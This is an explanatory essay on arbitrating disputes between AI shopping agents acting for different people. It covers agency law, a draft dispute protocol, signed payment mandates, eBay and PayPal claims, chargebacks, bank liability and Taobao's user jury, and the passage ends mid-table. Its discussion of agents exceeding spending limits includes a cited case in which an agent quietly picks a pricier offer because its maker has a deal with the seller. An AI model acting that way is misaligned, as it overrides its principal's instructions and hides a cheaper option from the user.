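# Who should arbitrate disputes between AI agents acting for different people

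## What a dispute between two AI agents is and what an arbiter must do

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that searches, negotiates, places orders and pays on someone's behalf. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for, who gains or loses by its deals. When two agents make a deal for different principals and one side objects to what it got, an arbiter must decide where the money goes. The arbiter may be a person, a crowd or another program. "Arbitrator" has a narrower legal meaning, explained below.

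Suppose Ana wants a list of firms to sell to. Her agent finds Ben's agent, which sells company data, and pays it $40 for 500 "current" company records. All 500 arrive, but 60 are out of date because the firms have moved, closed or changed their directors. Ana's agent took "current" to mean correct on the day of sale, while Ben's agent took it to mean taken from the newest edition of Ben's database, which Ben updates every quarter. Neither agent asked what the other meant. Ana wants the $40 back, but Ben thinks the file matches the advertisement. At 8 cents a record, the 60 outdated records cost $4.80.

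### Why the parties are Ana and Ben

Neither agent can be a party to this dispute, because an agent cannot sue, cannot own the $40 and has nothing to lose if a ruling goes against it. Fisher and McCormack (2026) write in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, "An agent has no independent legal existence." On their account, what matters is whose authority the agent acts under and where that authority stops. McCormack runs the American Arbitration Association, which sells dispute resolution, so she has an interest in the subject, but the point doesn't depend on her opinion.

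Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, reach this conclusion through the law of agency, the body of rules on one person acting for another. Suppose you tell a human assistant to spend up to $100 on a courier and the assistant spends $150. If the extra was beyond the assistant's authority, the assistant owes you the $50. The threat of having to repay does much to keep human agents in line, but it can't work on software, which has no money of its own. An agent may control a wallet, but a developer fills it and lets the agent spend from it without approving each purchase, as Grigera Naón (2026) describes in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*. So when an agent makes a mistake, the loss always falls on some person or firm, and the dispute is about which one.

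The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, or *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), turns this into a procedure. Stone, of the company SwarmSync.AI, submitted it as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft has no official standing there, but few other documents describe an agent dispute from start to finish. Under ADRP, an agent may raise a flag when something looks wrong, and only a principal may file a claim. For a deal of Ana's size, the flag lapses after 72 hours if the principal does nothing. This fits the law well, but it means a person must look at a $40 problem within three days, which is the chore Ana bought an agent to avoid. A principal can name a delegate in advance, such as a compliance team, though that helps a large firm more than it helps Ana.

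### Four kinds of dispute

Ana and Ben could have fallen out in other ways, and the differences decide what sort of arbiter they need.

Ana's agent might have paid for a file and received nothing. Records usually settle this, because a program holding the money can check whether the file reached the agreed address before the deadline. The exception is when the two sides' logs conflict, for instance because Ben's agent sent the file and Ana's server rejected it. Settling the dispute then requires a record that neither side controls.

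Or the wrong thing might have arrived, say 440 records, or 500 records of firms in another country. A program can count rows and read a country code. What else it can check depends on the goods. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that programs can verify software and that its errors surface quickly, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner. They are explaining where agents perform well, but the same distinction applies to deliveries. Company records fall in between. A program can compare a registered address with a public register, but it will struggle to determine whether the person listed is the right one to call.

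Ana and Ben's dispute is about unclear terms. Both agents' logs are accurate, so no log will settle it. The arbiter has to decide what "current" meant in this deal, using evidence that is open to interpretation: the wording of Ben's advertisement, what other data sellers mean by the word, and whether anyone could expect freshly checked records at 8 cents each. Stone estimates that about 40% of the cases on Kleros, a service in which paid jurors decide disputes, depend on ambiguous specifications. The draft's introduction gives no count to support the figure, so it is a rough guide at best.

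Last, an agent may exceed its own principal's instructions. If Ana had capped the purchase at $25 and her agent had paid $40 for 500 perfect records, Ben would have done nothing wrong. Ana's complaint would be first against whoever supplied her agent, and Fisher and McCormack note that nobody has settled whether that is the company that built it, the company that deployed it or the user who configured it. Ben can normally keep the money if there was good reason to think the agent had authority to spend it. Ben becomes part of the dispute if Ana's agent carried a mandate, a signed record of what its principal had authorised, and Ben's agent could see the $25 limit in it.

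A program can easily compare 40 with 25, but limits that nobody wrote down are much harder to check. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Agency law handles such cases through implied authority, meaning what the agent could reasonably understand its task to allow. Even that can be unclear when prices spike after an outbreak of bird flu. Riedl and Desai also describe an overreach that may never become a dispute. A user asks for an item under $500, and the agent finds it at $450 and at $425. It picks the $450 offer because the agent's maker has an arrangement with that seller. The user never learns of the cheaper offer and so has no reason to complain.

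### What a signature proves

Agents' deals leave unusually good records, and it is tempting to think that good records can decide everything. It helps to follow one through.

Before paying, Ana's agent signs the order. It combines the order's text with a secret number, the private key, to produce a signature that nobody could make without the key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify it. On delivery, Ben's agent computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any character in the file changes, and signs the hash together with the time. By checking both signatures and the hash, an arbiter can confirm that the holder of Ana's agent's key approved the words "500 current company records, $40", and that the file in dispute is the one Ben's agent recorded. All of these checks pass even though 60 records are out of date, because they don't compare the records with the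 companies they describe.

A valid signature doesn't identify a person either. Fisher and McCormack explain that a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers, can prove that a particular key signed something but not that the key belongs to a particular officer of a particular company. How easily Ana can find Ben therefore depends on how her agent paid. If Ben takes card payments, a bank has checked his identity, but if her agent paid a bare cryptocurrency wallet, there may be nobody she can name.

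Stone designs the whole protocol around this gap between proof of action and proof of performance. Code alone settles a dispute when a signature fails, someone has altered the log, a purchase breaks a limit in the mandate, the agent's authorisation had expired, timestamps are in an impossible order, or an outside data source contradicts the delivery record. Disputes over poor quality, ambiguous terms, or goods that match the order exactly but do not suit the buyer's purpose go to an arbiter. Code can settle a dispute over a missed deadline if the order stated the deadline; otherwise, that goes to an arbiter too.

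Whether a program can settle a dispute depends on how the order is worded. If the two agents had agreed that Ben would check every record within 30 days before delivery and put the date in each row, a program could have compared the 500 dates with the delivery date. Ana's dispute would then have been about wrong goods instead of unclear terms, and a machine could have ruled on it for almost nothing. Stone wants every order to contain such checks and treats 72 hours of silence from the buyer as acceptance. But people do not write orders this way, and Stone concedes that without a tool to turn plain English into checks, fewer than half of disputes would settle automatically and the scheme would not cover its costs on deals under $10. Even with better wording, Ben still fills in the dates himself. Unless the program can consult a source outside Ben's control, it confirms only that Ben claimed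 to have checked.

### What an arbiter does, and seven tests

Ana and Ben do not have to start with an arbiter. In negotiation, they or their agents look for terms both will accept. For example, Ben might offer $4.80 and a fresh file. In mediation, a third person helps them reach terms but cannot impose any. In arbitration, someone the parties agreed to makes a private, binding decision, which courts will normally enforce. In the strict sense, an arbitrator is the person who makes that decision. Escrow does not settle the dispute, but it ensures that the loser cannot refuse to pay, because a third party or a program holds the $40 until the deal is complete or an arbiter has ruled.

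An arbiter has to establish what happened and what the deal required, then choose a remedy and get the money moved. The choice of remedy usually gets less attention than it deserves. Stone allows three rulings: release the money to the seller, refund the buyer, or split the sum in stated fractions. If Ana's fair share of a $40 payment is $4.80, an arbiter that can only release or refund the whole sum will give her either $4.80 too little or $35.20 too much.

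Seven tests separate a good arbiter from a bad one. The first is accuracy, which means that an informed outsider with the same evidence would rule the same way. This is hard to measure because there is no known correct ruling to compare against. Neutrality depends largely on who picks the arbiter and who pays. Stone's scheme selects the panel by a verifiable random draw, so neither Ana nor Ben can choose it, but SwarmSync compiles the list of candidates, which gives it a good deal of influence that is easy to overlook. Speed matters because the money sits idle until the dispute is settled. Stone gives a panel of AI arbiters four hours and a human panel 24.

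Of the tests an arbiter must pass, designers most easily overlook resistance to gaming. If the buyer got a refund whenever the arbiter missed its deadline, a dishonest buyer could win by flooding the arbiter with junk claims. Stone recommends keeping the money in escrow and handing the case to a fallback panel instead, although the draft's table of settings still lists a refund to the buyer. An appeal costs more and takes longer. In Stone's design, appeals go to five arbiters, with a window of 12 hours after an AI ruling and 48 hours after a human one. The final ruling is enforced through escrow if there is one, or otherwise through a court.

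The remaining test is cost relative to the sum at stake, and it rules out most of the traditional options for Ana. To sue, she would need Ben's legal name and address and some hours of her own time or a lawyer's. Even if the court charged nothing, one hour of a lawyer's time would normally cost more than $40. An ordinary arbitrator must also be paid to read the file, hear both sides and write a decision. Stone's human panel is a simpler version of this, and its filing fee starts at $50. Stone's AI panel takes deals of up to $1,000 and charges 10% of the value, with a minimum of $1, so Ana would pay $4.

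Under these rules the winner gets the fee back. Write *v* for what Ana recovers if she wins, *c* for the fee she forfeits if she loses and *p* for her chance of winning. Filing pays when *pv* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *c*/(*c* + *v*). That gives the chance of winning she needs before a claim is worth making:

| Filing fee | Claiming the full $40 | Claiming $4.80 for the stale records |
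|---|---|---|
| Human panel, $50 | 56% | 91% |
| AI panel, $4 | 9% | 45% |

The figures make both panels look better than they are because they leave out the value of Ana's time. If she values an hour at $20, spending a quarter of an hour on the claim costs her $5, which wipes out the $4.80 before anyone rules. The figures also show an incentive to demand the full $40 on a weak case when filing is cheap. Stone addresses this by taking the whole fee from a frivolous filer and half of it from one who loses on a new point.

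### How much agents trade

Agents do not yet buy much, and the total depends heavily on the method of counting. Hobart-Williams (2026), in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, quotes Visa's chief executive in October calling agent payments "very small" beside the rest of the business. The article also quotes research, cited by Mastercard, that puts agents at 0.4% of the world's online purchases and 0.2% of their value. Growth is fast. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which covers merchants that use this fraud-prevention firm, puts agent orders in the last days of November at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season, with an average order of $218 against $98 for direct purchases. Those figures mostly reflect agents buying from shops, while software paying software runs largely over x402, a protocol through which an agent pays for an online service when requesting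 it. Grigera Naón reports a count of more than 138 million such payments on Base, a blockchain, by the third quarter of 2026, over 87% of them for less than 10 cents. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million x402 payments worth $44.1 million and classed 85% of them as fictitious or as transfers inside one linked group of wallets. Genuine trade was somewhere between $188,000 and $20.3 million.

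At these sizes, most payments between agents are not worth disputing under any system that charges a fee. Stone's $1 minimum is more than ten times the price of a typical x402 call, and the draft gives no dispute window to deals that complete payment and delivery in one step. Disputes worth an arbiter's fee are more likely to come from orders like those in Forter's data. Agents place these orders with shops whose platforms and card networks have handled complaints from human buyers for decades.

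## Platforms and card networks as judges: eBay, PayPal and chargebacks

By the early 2010s eBay, the online marketplace, was settling more disputes than any other online system. Rule (2013), in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress*, put the number at more than 60 million a year, roughly 200 times the number of civil cases then filed annually in US federal district courts. Rule ran dispute resolution for eBay and its payment company, PayPal, from 2003 to 2011. The comparison overstates eBay's role as a judge, since most American lawsuits go to state courts and tens of millions of the 60 million disputes needed no judge.

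### How eBay settles a claim

Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel (2014), in *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process*, describe how eBay handles a seller's complaint that a winning bidder never paid. Software asks the bidder to pay, prove an earlier payment or request a cancellation. If the bidder doesn't reply, or the reply doesn't satisfy the seller, the seller can put a strike on the bidder's account. eBay suspends accounts that collect too many strikes too quickly. A bidder's first appeal succeeds automatically, and staff read cases only from the second appeal, so tens of thousands of human decisions can be enough for tens of millions of disputes. The scheme is tolerable because the stakes in each case are low. The seller still has the goods and has lost only eBay's fee on the sale, and an honest bidder can reverse a first wrong strike by appealing.

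Buyers have more to lose because they pay before the goods arrive. Their claims averaged about $75 for items that never came and $100 for items that differed from the listing. Suppose Ben had sold Ana the file through eBay under the rules of 2014. The site would have asked her what had gone wrong and what she wanted done about it. It accepted claims only for items that never arrived or didn't match the listing, so a buyer who had changed her mind could not file one. Ana would have had 30 days after delivery to write to Ben through eBay's messaging system. If they hadn't settled within three business days, she could have passed the case to eBay's staff, who would have ruled within 48 hours, about a week after her first message.

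Ana would have paid no fee. eBay chose and paid the people who decided disputes, and it also handled appeals. Ben's consent hardly mattered, because PayPal could hold the disputed sum in his account and return it to her. PayPal followed much the same sequence for purchases on other sites. The buyer opened a dispute, talked to the seller, and asked PayPal to decide if they couldn't agree.

The weak point is that eBay's staff decided only whether to refund the full price plus the original shipping, so a ruling would have given Ana $40 or nothing. She could have got the $4.80 for the stale records only if Ben had agreed to it in the first few days. eBay had sometimes been more flexible. ChannelX (2009), a trade news site, reported that eBay itself sent one buyer the cost of replacement parts for a purchase.

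eBay's guarantee also limited compensation to the purchase price. Del Duca and colleagues give the example of a phone whose faulty battery sets fire to the buyer's house. Under the guarantee, the buyer gets back the price of the phone and must go to court for the rest of the loss. eBay excluded services too, which is a problem for agents because much of what software sells to other software is a service.

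### What disputes do to buyers' spending

Rule had to persuade eBay's executives that all this paid for itself. Satisfaction surveys were little help because users' satisfaction depended on whether they won, and the company could raise the scores whenever it liked by paying more claims. So Rule's team looked at how much buyers spent afterwards. It took many hundreds of thousands of buyer accounts active in one month and separated those that filed a dispute that month from the rest. For each account, it divided spending in the three months after by spending in the three months before. A buyer whose spending rose from $300 to $342 would score 114%.

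Buyers without a dispute scored about 108%, and buyers with one scored about 114%. Buyers who reached an agreement with the seller scored highest, at about 117%, compared with 114% for those who won outright. Even buyers whom eBay found to be at fault scored higher than those who had never complained. Only buyers whose cases lasted more than six weeks scored lower, and they made up less than 1% of the accounts.

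Rule calls this a backward-looking A/B test, but disputes weren't randomly assigned. The gain was much larger for buyers filing their first dispute. Many of them were presumably new to the site, and new customers often spend more in their second three months than in their first, with or without a dispute. The gain held both for people spending $100 a month and for people spending over $1,000, so it isn't just that heavy buyers complain more. However, this check doesn't account for buyers whose spending was already rising. Rule also had a commercial interest, since by then he headed Modria, a company that made dispute software.

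The comparisons among buyers who did file are more reliable, though the slow cases may also have been more contentious. Buyers told eBay that they would rather lose quickly than wait, which Rule attributes to people valuing their time more than the money on small purchases.

### Whose side a platform takes

Ben might reasonably distrust this arrangement, because eBay writes the rules, employs the judge, controls the money and earns a fee whenever a seller makes a sale. The fee might be expected to make eBay favour sellers, but EcommerceBytes, a news site for online sellers, reported in December 2015 that sellers thought eBay sided with buyers over damaged goods. The rating system also favoured buyers, who could leave a seller a negative rating, while sellers could leave only positive ones.

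Platforms probably favor buyers because buyers can leave more easily. A seller who moves to another site loses years of ratings, while a buyer can shop elsewhere in a minute. If so, the bias depends on who can more easily leave and may have little to do with who pays the fee. Large sellers would then be the exception, because losing them would hurt the platform.

eBay's defenders reply that a platform that judges badly loses business. There is some evidence for this. Hui, Saeedi, Shen and Sundaresan (2016), in *Reputation and Regulations*, studied eBay's badge for reputable sellers together with its buyer protection. Protection reduced the extra that buyers would pay for the badge, presumably because an unknown seller is less of a gamble when eBay will refund you. Sellers' quality went up, poor sellers left the site at a higher rate, and the market as a whole gained on their estimates. So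 the guarantee did discipline sellers.

But a guarantee can do that without getting each case right, and Rule's figures are a problem for the reply. If buyers who lost still went on to spend more than buyers who had never complained, eBay could have rejected many sound claims without losing customers, as long as it did so quickly. His figures also cover only buyers' spending, so they leave out sellers who lost unfairly and quit.

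A platform has one advantage as a judge, which is its record of users' past behavior. eBay told ChannelX that when it was one person's word against another's, it would look at both sides' histories, including earlier claims. An outside arbiter who sees only a single case cannot spot a buyer who repeatedly reports broken items. But looking at histories also puts an honest buyer who has had a run of bad luck at a disadvantage by the fourth claim.

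It is unclear whether the threat of lost business will still influence platforms when agents do the shopping. Rule's theory is that people barely remember which site sold them something until a purchase goes wrong, and that handling their complaint well makes them loyal. If Ana's agent files the claim and collects the refund, she may never form an impression of the site. But an agent provider could track the outcomes of thousands of claims and send its users' orders to whichever platform refunds most readily. That would put more pressure on platforms than any human shopper does, and push them further towards favouring buyers.

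### Chargebacks

If Ana's agent had paid by card, she could also have asked for a chargeback, which reverses a card payment. She complains to the issuer, the bank that gave her the card. The issuer checks that her complaint fits one of the grounds the card network allows, such as goods that never arrived or differ from their description, or a payment she did not authorise. It then credits her account and claims the money from Ben's bank through Visa or Mastercard, and Ben's bank takes it from Ben.

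Ben can accept that or send evidence, such as the listing, the delivery log and the signed order, which his bank passes back to hers. Her bank can then drop the claim or pursue it. If the two banks still disagree, either can ask the card network to rule, and the losing bank pays a fee that normally runs to hundreds of dollars. Nobody goes that far over a $40 file, so in most small cases the buyer's bank makes the only ruling.

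Card disputes are slower than eBay's. For consumer credit cards, US Regulation Z gives the issuer up to two billing cycles, and never more than 90 days, to resolve a dispute. If Ana bought the list for her firm, she would have to rely on the network's own rules. The Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for US retail banks, notes in its white paper *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) that the networks go beyond the law. They have voluntarily freed cardholders from all liability for unauthorised payments and added further chargeback rights. The fees merchants pay to accept cards cover the cost.

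The buyer thus picks the first judge by picking a bank, and that bank wants to keep the buyer's business and risks little of its own money. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a June 2026 guide from the law firm Goodwin, the merchant bears the loss in practice, and may face penalties or lose the ability to take cards after too many chargebacks. Contesting a claim also costs money. If Ben pays someone $15 to assemble the evidence, fighting over $40 makes sense only if his chance of winning is above 37.5%. That makes it easier to get away with false claims. Goodwin describes buyers who regret a purchase and claim that the seller failed to deliver what was promised.

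It is hard to establish how often cardholders file false claims, because honest and dishonest cardholders file the same complaint, and a merchant who gives up may only have decided that $40 wasn't worth the trouble. Many of the estimates come from firms that sell help with chargebacks and have an incentive to overestimate. Filing is free for the cardholder, so no fee discourages weak claims. In Rule's data, the rise in a buyer's spending on eBay also disappeared when the buyer went to the card issuer instead.

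### When an agent does the buying

Ana's bank can see that her agent spent $40 with Ben, but not that she had told the agent to spend no more than $25. Panellists at the November 2026 conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large US banks, discussed how banks might verify what a shopper had delegated, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026).

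Even if the bank did know, US law would often leave Ana liable. As Goodwin explains, the rules for debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account presume that she authorised a payment if she gave the agent her credentials, even if the agent went beyond what she intended. For credit cards, the test is whether the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, and an agent that overstepped arguably did. For business payments and wire transfers, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, and if the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is bound even by a payment that nobody authorised.

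A credit card also lets Ana dispute charges for goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. That would help with the 60 stale records, but not if the agent had paid $40 for 500 perfect records when her limit was $25.

Goodwin gives a harder example, in which an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the traveller set but leaves only an hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The traveller could say that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, so the purchase was never authorised, but the airline sold exactly the ticket the agent ordered. Goodwin thinks the dispute between the traveller and the agent's provider has to be decided case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The provider could avoid such disputes by asking users to approve every purchase and its terms, but then there would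 be less reason to use an agent.

Shops also face this risk. Large merchants can use their contracts to shift it to the agent's provider, but Goodwin doubts that small ones have the leverage to do so.

### What a signed mandate adds

Two schemes are meant to give the judge the missing evidence. Google announced one of them, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for secure login, is now developing it further. AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, defines two linked sets of signed records, one for what the agent buys and one for how it pays.

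If Ana is going to be away from her desk, her agent first drafts an "open" mandate listing her conditions: 500 company records, at most $25, valid until tomorrow. A screen run by ordinary code, not an AI model, shows her the conditions, and she signs. The agent finds Ben, whose shop signs a checkout stating the goods and the $40 price. The agent then signs a "closed" mandate, which a hash ties to that exact checkout. Before completing the sale, Ben's software must compare the two mandates. Because $40 is over Ana's limit, it has to refuse and return a signed receipt recording the error. If Ben's software ignores the limit and takes the money, an arbiter can see this in the records and put the loss on him.

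Once the signatures, hashes and receipts are verified, the mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute of what the user and each business saw. The specification leaves other matters to others, including who decides the dispute, how long anyone must keep the records and how to retrieve them.

That is a real improvement for the $25 case, but it helps much less in Ana's actual case. Her agent drafted the mandate, and AP2 does not prescribe how an agent should turn a person's wishes into conditions. If she wanted records checked this month and the agent wrote "current", she signed a mandate for "current" records. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a security study of the protocol, points out more generally that correct signatures don't make the information behind a mandate trustworthy. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready merchants are for agents, adds that mandates work only where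 a merchant has adopted them. A mandate also cannot show whether the records Ben delivered were any good.

In March 2026, Mastercard announced the other scheme, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, promises "a clear audit trail" for resolving disputes quickly and fairly in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*. But the technical draft, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), lists dispute resolution as outside its scope. Software enforces the amount, payee and merchant, while product name, brand, colour and size are included only for information.

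One of the draft's examples is an order for a racket and some balls under $300 from a particular tennis shop. If the agent bought a child's racket for $280 from that shop, the amount, payee and merchant would all pass the checks. The buyer would have a strong complaint, but the shop could produce a record with her signature showing that the agent had stayed within its limits. This can leave her worse off than she would be without the record. The record does narrow the dispute, because an arbiter no longer has to ask whether she employed the agent or how much it could spend, only whether "a racket" meant one for an adult.

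More precise orders would help, which is also an assumption of Stone's protocol. *Get In, Decide, Prove* describes RAILS, a proposal in which each order states its acceptance criteria and no significant payment may be based on evidence below an agreed grade. PayPal has suggested embedding mandates in its payment processing so that the evidence accompanies each payment.

### Who bears agents' mistakes in late 2026

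In the autumn of 2026 most banks put losses caused by AI agents on the customer. Bank of America, Capital One, ING and others warned consumers to be careful what they let agents do. *Your AI can shop for you*, an October report by the Utah broadcaster KSL, interpreted the banks' warnings to mean that shoppers may have to pay when their agents misunderstand them. In November Wells Fargo changed its online terms to make customers responsible for how their agents handle their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that by December the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting such losses to customers. An enforcement attorney from New York, speaking at the Clearing House conference, wanted the companies that supply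 the AI to pay when their software exceeds its instructions.

American Express, by contrast, has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* found in November that no other card provider offered such protection. Registration lets American Express choose which agents it insures, and presumably drop those that make too many mistakes. The promise also lets the company refund the child's racket without anyone deciding what the buyer meant. The risk is that many people will file claims when they have simply changed their minds.

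Visa's rules, as Goodwin describes them, require an agent's provider to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match them and keep records of each transaction. Following the rules probably protects a provider from Visa's fines, but the customer can still sue. Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International have agreed to work on shared principles for identifying agents, although each would keep making its own decisions, according to Electronic Payments International. EMVCo, the standards body for card payments, was still collecting comments in September on a draft framework for agents' card payments, as Digital Transactions' *EMVCo's Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports.

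Banks disagree on whether to let agents pay. In a survey by Darwinium, which sells fraud detection, 48% of responding banks allowed AI transactions by default and checked for problems afterwards, while 31% blocked them unless someone had explicitly permitted them (American Banker, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*).

The payment method Ana's agent chooses may matter more to her than any of this. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents seeking lower prices may route payments over new systems that lack the card networks' protections, including some that use stablecoins (cryptocurrencies pegged to an ordinary currency). The association represents banks that issue cards, so it has an interest in the warning, but the risk is clear. If Ana's agent saves her 50 cents by paying Ben's wallet directly, she loses the bank that would have heard her complaint, and she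 may not find out until she needs to make one.

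## Taobao's jury of ordinary buyers and sellers

Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the shopping site Taobao, let Taobao's users judge one another's disputes. It opened the jury in December 2012 for sellers contesting penalties from Taobao, and extended it in June 2013 to buyers' complaints about sellers. *How Taobao Is Crowdsourcing Justice in Online Shopping Disputes*, an article on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, describes the volunteer jurors as a way to ease the workload of the 400 or so employees who then handled complaints. Liu's *You Be the Judge*, an excerpt from a book on Chinese e-commerce, gives a different explanation, from a former employee who designed the jury. According to the employee, many disputes were too complicated for Taobao to settle alone, and the company thought bringing in users would be fairer.

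Taobao's jury had handled 16 million cases by the end of 2018, according to Kwan, Yang and Zhang in *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*. Some 4.3 million users had signed up as jurors, and 1.7 million of them had cast over 100 million votes. The vote count is probably too low, because it works out to about six votes a case and every verdict took at least seven. Lin (2025), in *Self-Regulatory ODR in China's e-Commerce Market*, cites 150 million votes by 2016. The 16 million cases also include some that Taobao itself brought, for example over abusive reviews, in which no buyer sought a refund.

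### From complaint to verdict

Suppose Ben had sold Ana the file on Taobao in 2017. If he had refused her a refund, she could have sent the case either to Taobao's staff or to the jury. Ben would have had no say in that choice, because Taobao required sellers to take part as a condition of keeping a shop there. Neither would have paid a fee.

Jurors were volunteers who had held an account for more than a year, had a good credit record on the site and had passed a test. Taobao did not pay them, but it gave them ten points for each dispute of this kind, whichever way they voted. The points raised their rank on a scale from level 1 to level 8. The most active jurors could also choose which charities received some of Alibaba's donations.

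Random assignment was the main defence against cheating. Taobao's software waited until enough cases had accumulated, shuffled them into packs and sent each pack to a random set of jurors. The jurors saw both sides' evidence but no names. They couldn't confer, and they learned the vote count only after the case ended. To swing his own case, Ben would have needed several friends among the jurors assigned to it. Those friends could have skipped other cases until his came up, but Taobao suspended jurors who kept skipping.

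A case ended as soon as one side had enough votes. The threshold was 16 at first, so a panel had between 16 and 31 members. Taobao wanted to send the jury more cases, so in August 2016 it lowered the threshold to seven, which reduced panels to between seven and 13 members. It raised the threshold back to 16 in January 2018. Stopping early doesn't change the result, because a side with seven votes would still have a majority if all 13 jurors voted.

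Taobao enforced the verdicts itself, by freezing the payment or taking the refund from the deposit that sellers left with the site. This suited goods that a buyer could check quickly. Alipay, Alibaba's payment service, held a buyer's money for up to 15 days, but Liu writes that buyers of rose seeds needed months to find out whether the seeds were genuine, and counterfeits ruined the market.

The losing side could ask Taobao's staff to review the case. Kwan and colleagues found fewer than 100 appeals among more than 600,000 cases. Lin cites a 2014 rule that made valid verdicts final, so perhaps many losers never tried to appeal. Ana would also have had the same trouble as on eBay, because jurors voted for either the buyer or the seller and so couldn't have awarded her $4.80.

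The median case took 73 minutes from the moment it reached the jury, while Taobao's staff normally needed three to four business days. Kwan and colleagues report a median of 40 minutes when seven votes were enough to decide a case and 22 hours when it took 16. Buyers waited longer than 73 minutes for a refund because the 73 minutes began only once the case was ready, and in the jury's early years they had up to three days to send in evidence.

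### Buyers judging sellers

Sellers complained that a jury with so many buyers on it would side with buyers. Kwan and colleagues looked for in-group bias, the tendency of jurors to favour their own side, in every buyer–seller dispute that the jury decided between June 2016 and February 2018. Their introduction gives the number of cases as more than 630,000, but their tables contain 618,329. About 155,500 jurors, four out of five of them buyers, cast 6.2 million votes on those cases.

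A small group of frequent jurors did most of the voting on Taobao disputes. The most active 1%, about 1,550 people, cast more than 70% of all votes, an average of some 2,800 each. The median juror voted on three cases.

Counting how often each group voted for sellers would not have shown bias, because jurors who were sellers might have happened to get cases in which the seller was right. Kwan and colleagues therefore compared jurors who had voted on the same case, using in essence this equation:

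*V* = *δ* + *β* × *S* + (age, sex, region, experience) + error

*V* is 1 if the juror voted for the seller and 0 if not, and *S* is 1 if the juror is a seller and 0 if not. *δ* is a separate number for each case that accounts for everything about the case itself, including how strong the evidence was. *β* is the remaining difference between how seller and buyer jurors vote. If ten buyers and three sellers judge Ana's claim, all 13 read the same file. If the sellers side with Ben more often, and this pattern holds over hundreds of thousands of cases, the difference must come from the jurors, and measuring it doesn't require knowing who should have won.

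This would still mislead if jurors picked their cases, for example if sellers on the jury skipped cases that the seller was bound to lose. Taobao did not record skipped cases, so Kwan and colleagues looked at who cast the sixth and seventh votes. Sellers made up 16.3% of these voters when the first five votes had all gone to the buyer, and 15.0% when all five had gone to the seller. If jurors had looked for cases their side would win, the second figure would have been higher than the first.

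Jurors who were sellers were 4.07 percentage points more likely than jurors who were buyers to vote for the seller. Because about 40% of all votes went to sellers, this is a relative difference of roughly 10%. The comparison can't show whether sellers unfairly favored sellers, buyers unfairly favored buyers, or both.

The bias was larger in close cases, though the study's confusingly worded introduction seems to say the opposite. Kwan and colleagues called a case ambiguous if its first three votes split two to one, then measured the gap among votes four to seven. In their tables, the gap is 3.34 points for clear cases and 4.51 for ambiguous ones, about a third larger. Their other definitions of a close case give increases of 28% to 68%. Presumably jurors fall back on their own experience of buying or selling when the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

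Among jurors with no experience, the gap was 23 points. It shrank by about 95%, to little more than one point, for the juror who cast the median vote, who had 133,547 experience points, or more than 10,000 cases. The median juror had only about 141 experience points, and the study's formula still gives a gap of about 14 points at that level. The overall bias is small because highly experienced jurors cast most of the votes.

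The gap could have narrowed partly because biased jurors quit sooner. But Kwan and colleagues found that it also narrowed among the same jurors over time, most clearly among those active on at least 25 days.

But a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean fairer judging. In separate analyses of the two groups, seller jurors voted for buyers more often as they gained experience, and buyer jurors did too, though only slightly. The sellers may have been learning to be impartial, but they may also have been adopting the outlook of a crowd in which buyers outnumbered them four to one.

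Jurors' voting became more partisan because on each visit they saw the results of their earlier cases next to their own votes. A buyer who had voted for the seller in four cases out of ten, but saw the seller win six, tended to favor buyers more afterward, and disappointed sellers likewise tended to favor sellers more. A one-standard-deviation rise in this kind of disappointment widened the gap between buyers' and sellers' votes by about six points, which is more than the average gap.

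### Why more jurors don't cure a shared bias

The usual argument for a jury comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose that *n* jurors, an odd number, vote independently, and that each is right with probability *p*. The probability that the majority is right is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *pᵏ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors out of *n*. With three jurors who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. Together that makes 78%. With 13 jurors it is 94%.

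All of this depends on the jurors making their mistakes separately. Now suppose that one case in five contains something that misleads nearly everybody, such as a polished video from a dishonest seller. In those cases each juror is right only 30% of the time, and in the others 80%. The average juror is still right 70% of the time, but the panel is much worse than Condorcet's formula predicts:

| | 1 juror | 3 jurors | 13 jurors | 31 jurors |
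|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 70% of the time, independently | 70% | 78% | 94% | 99% |
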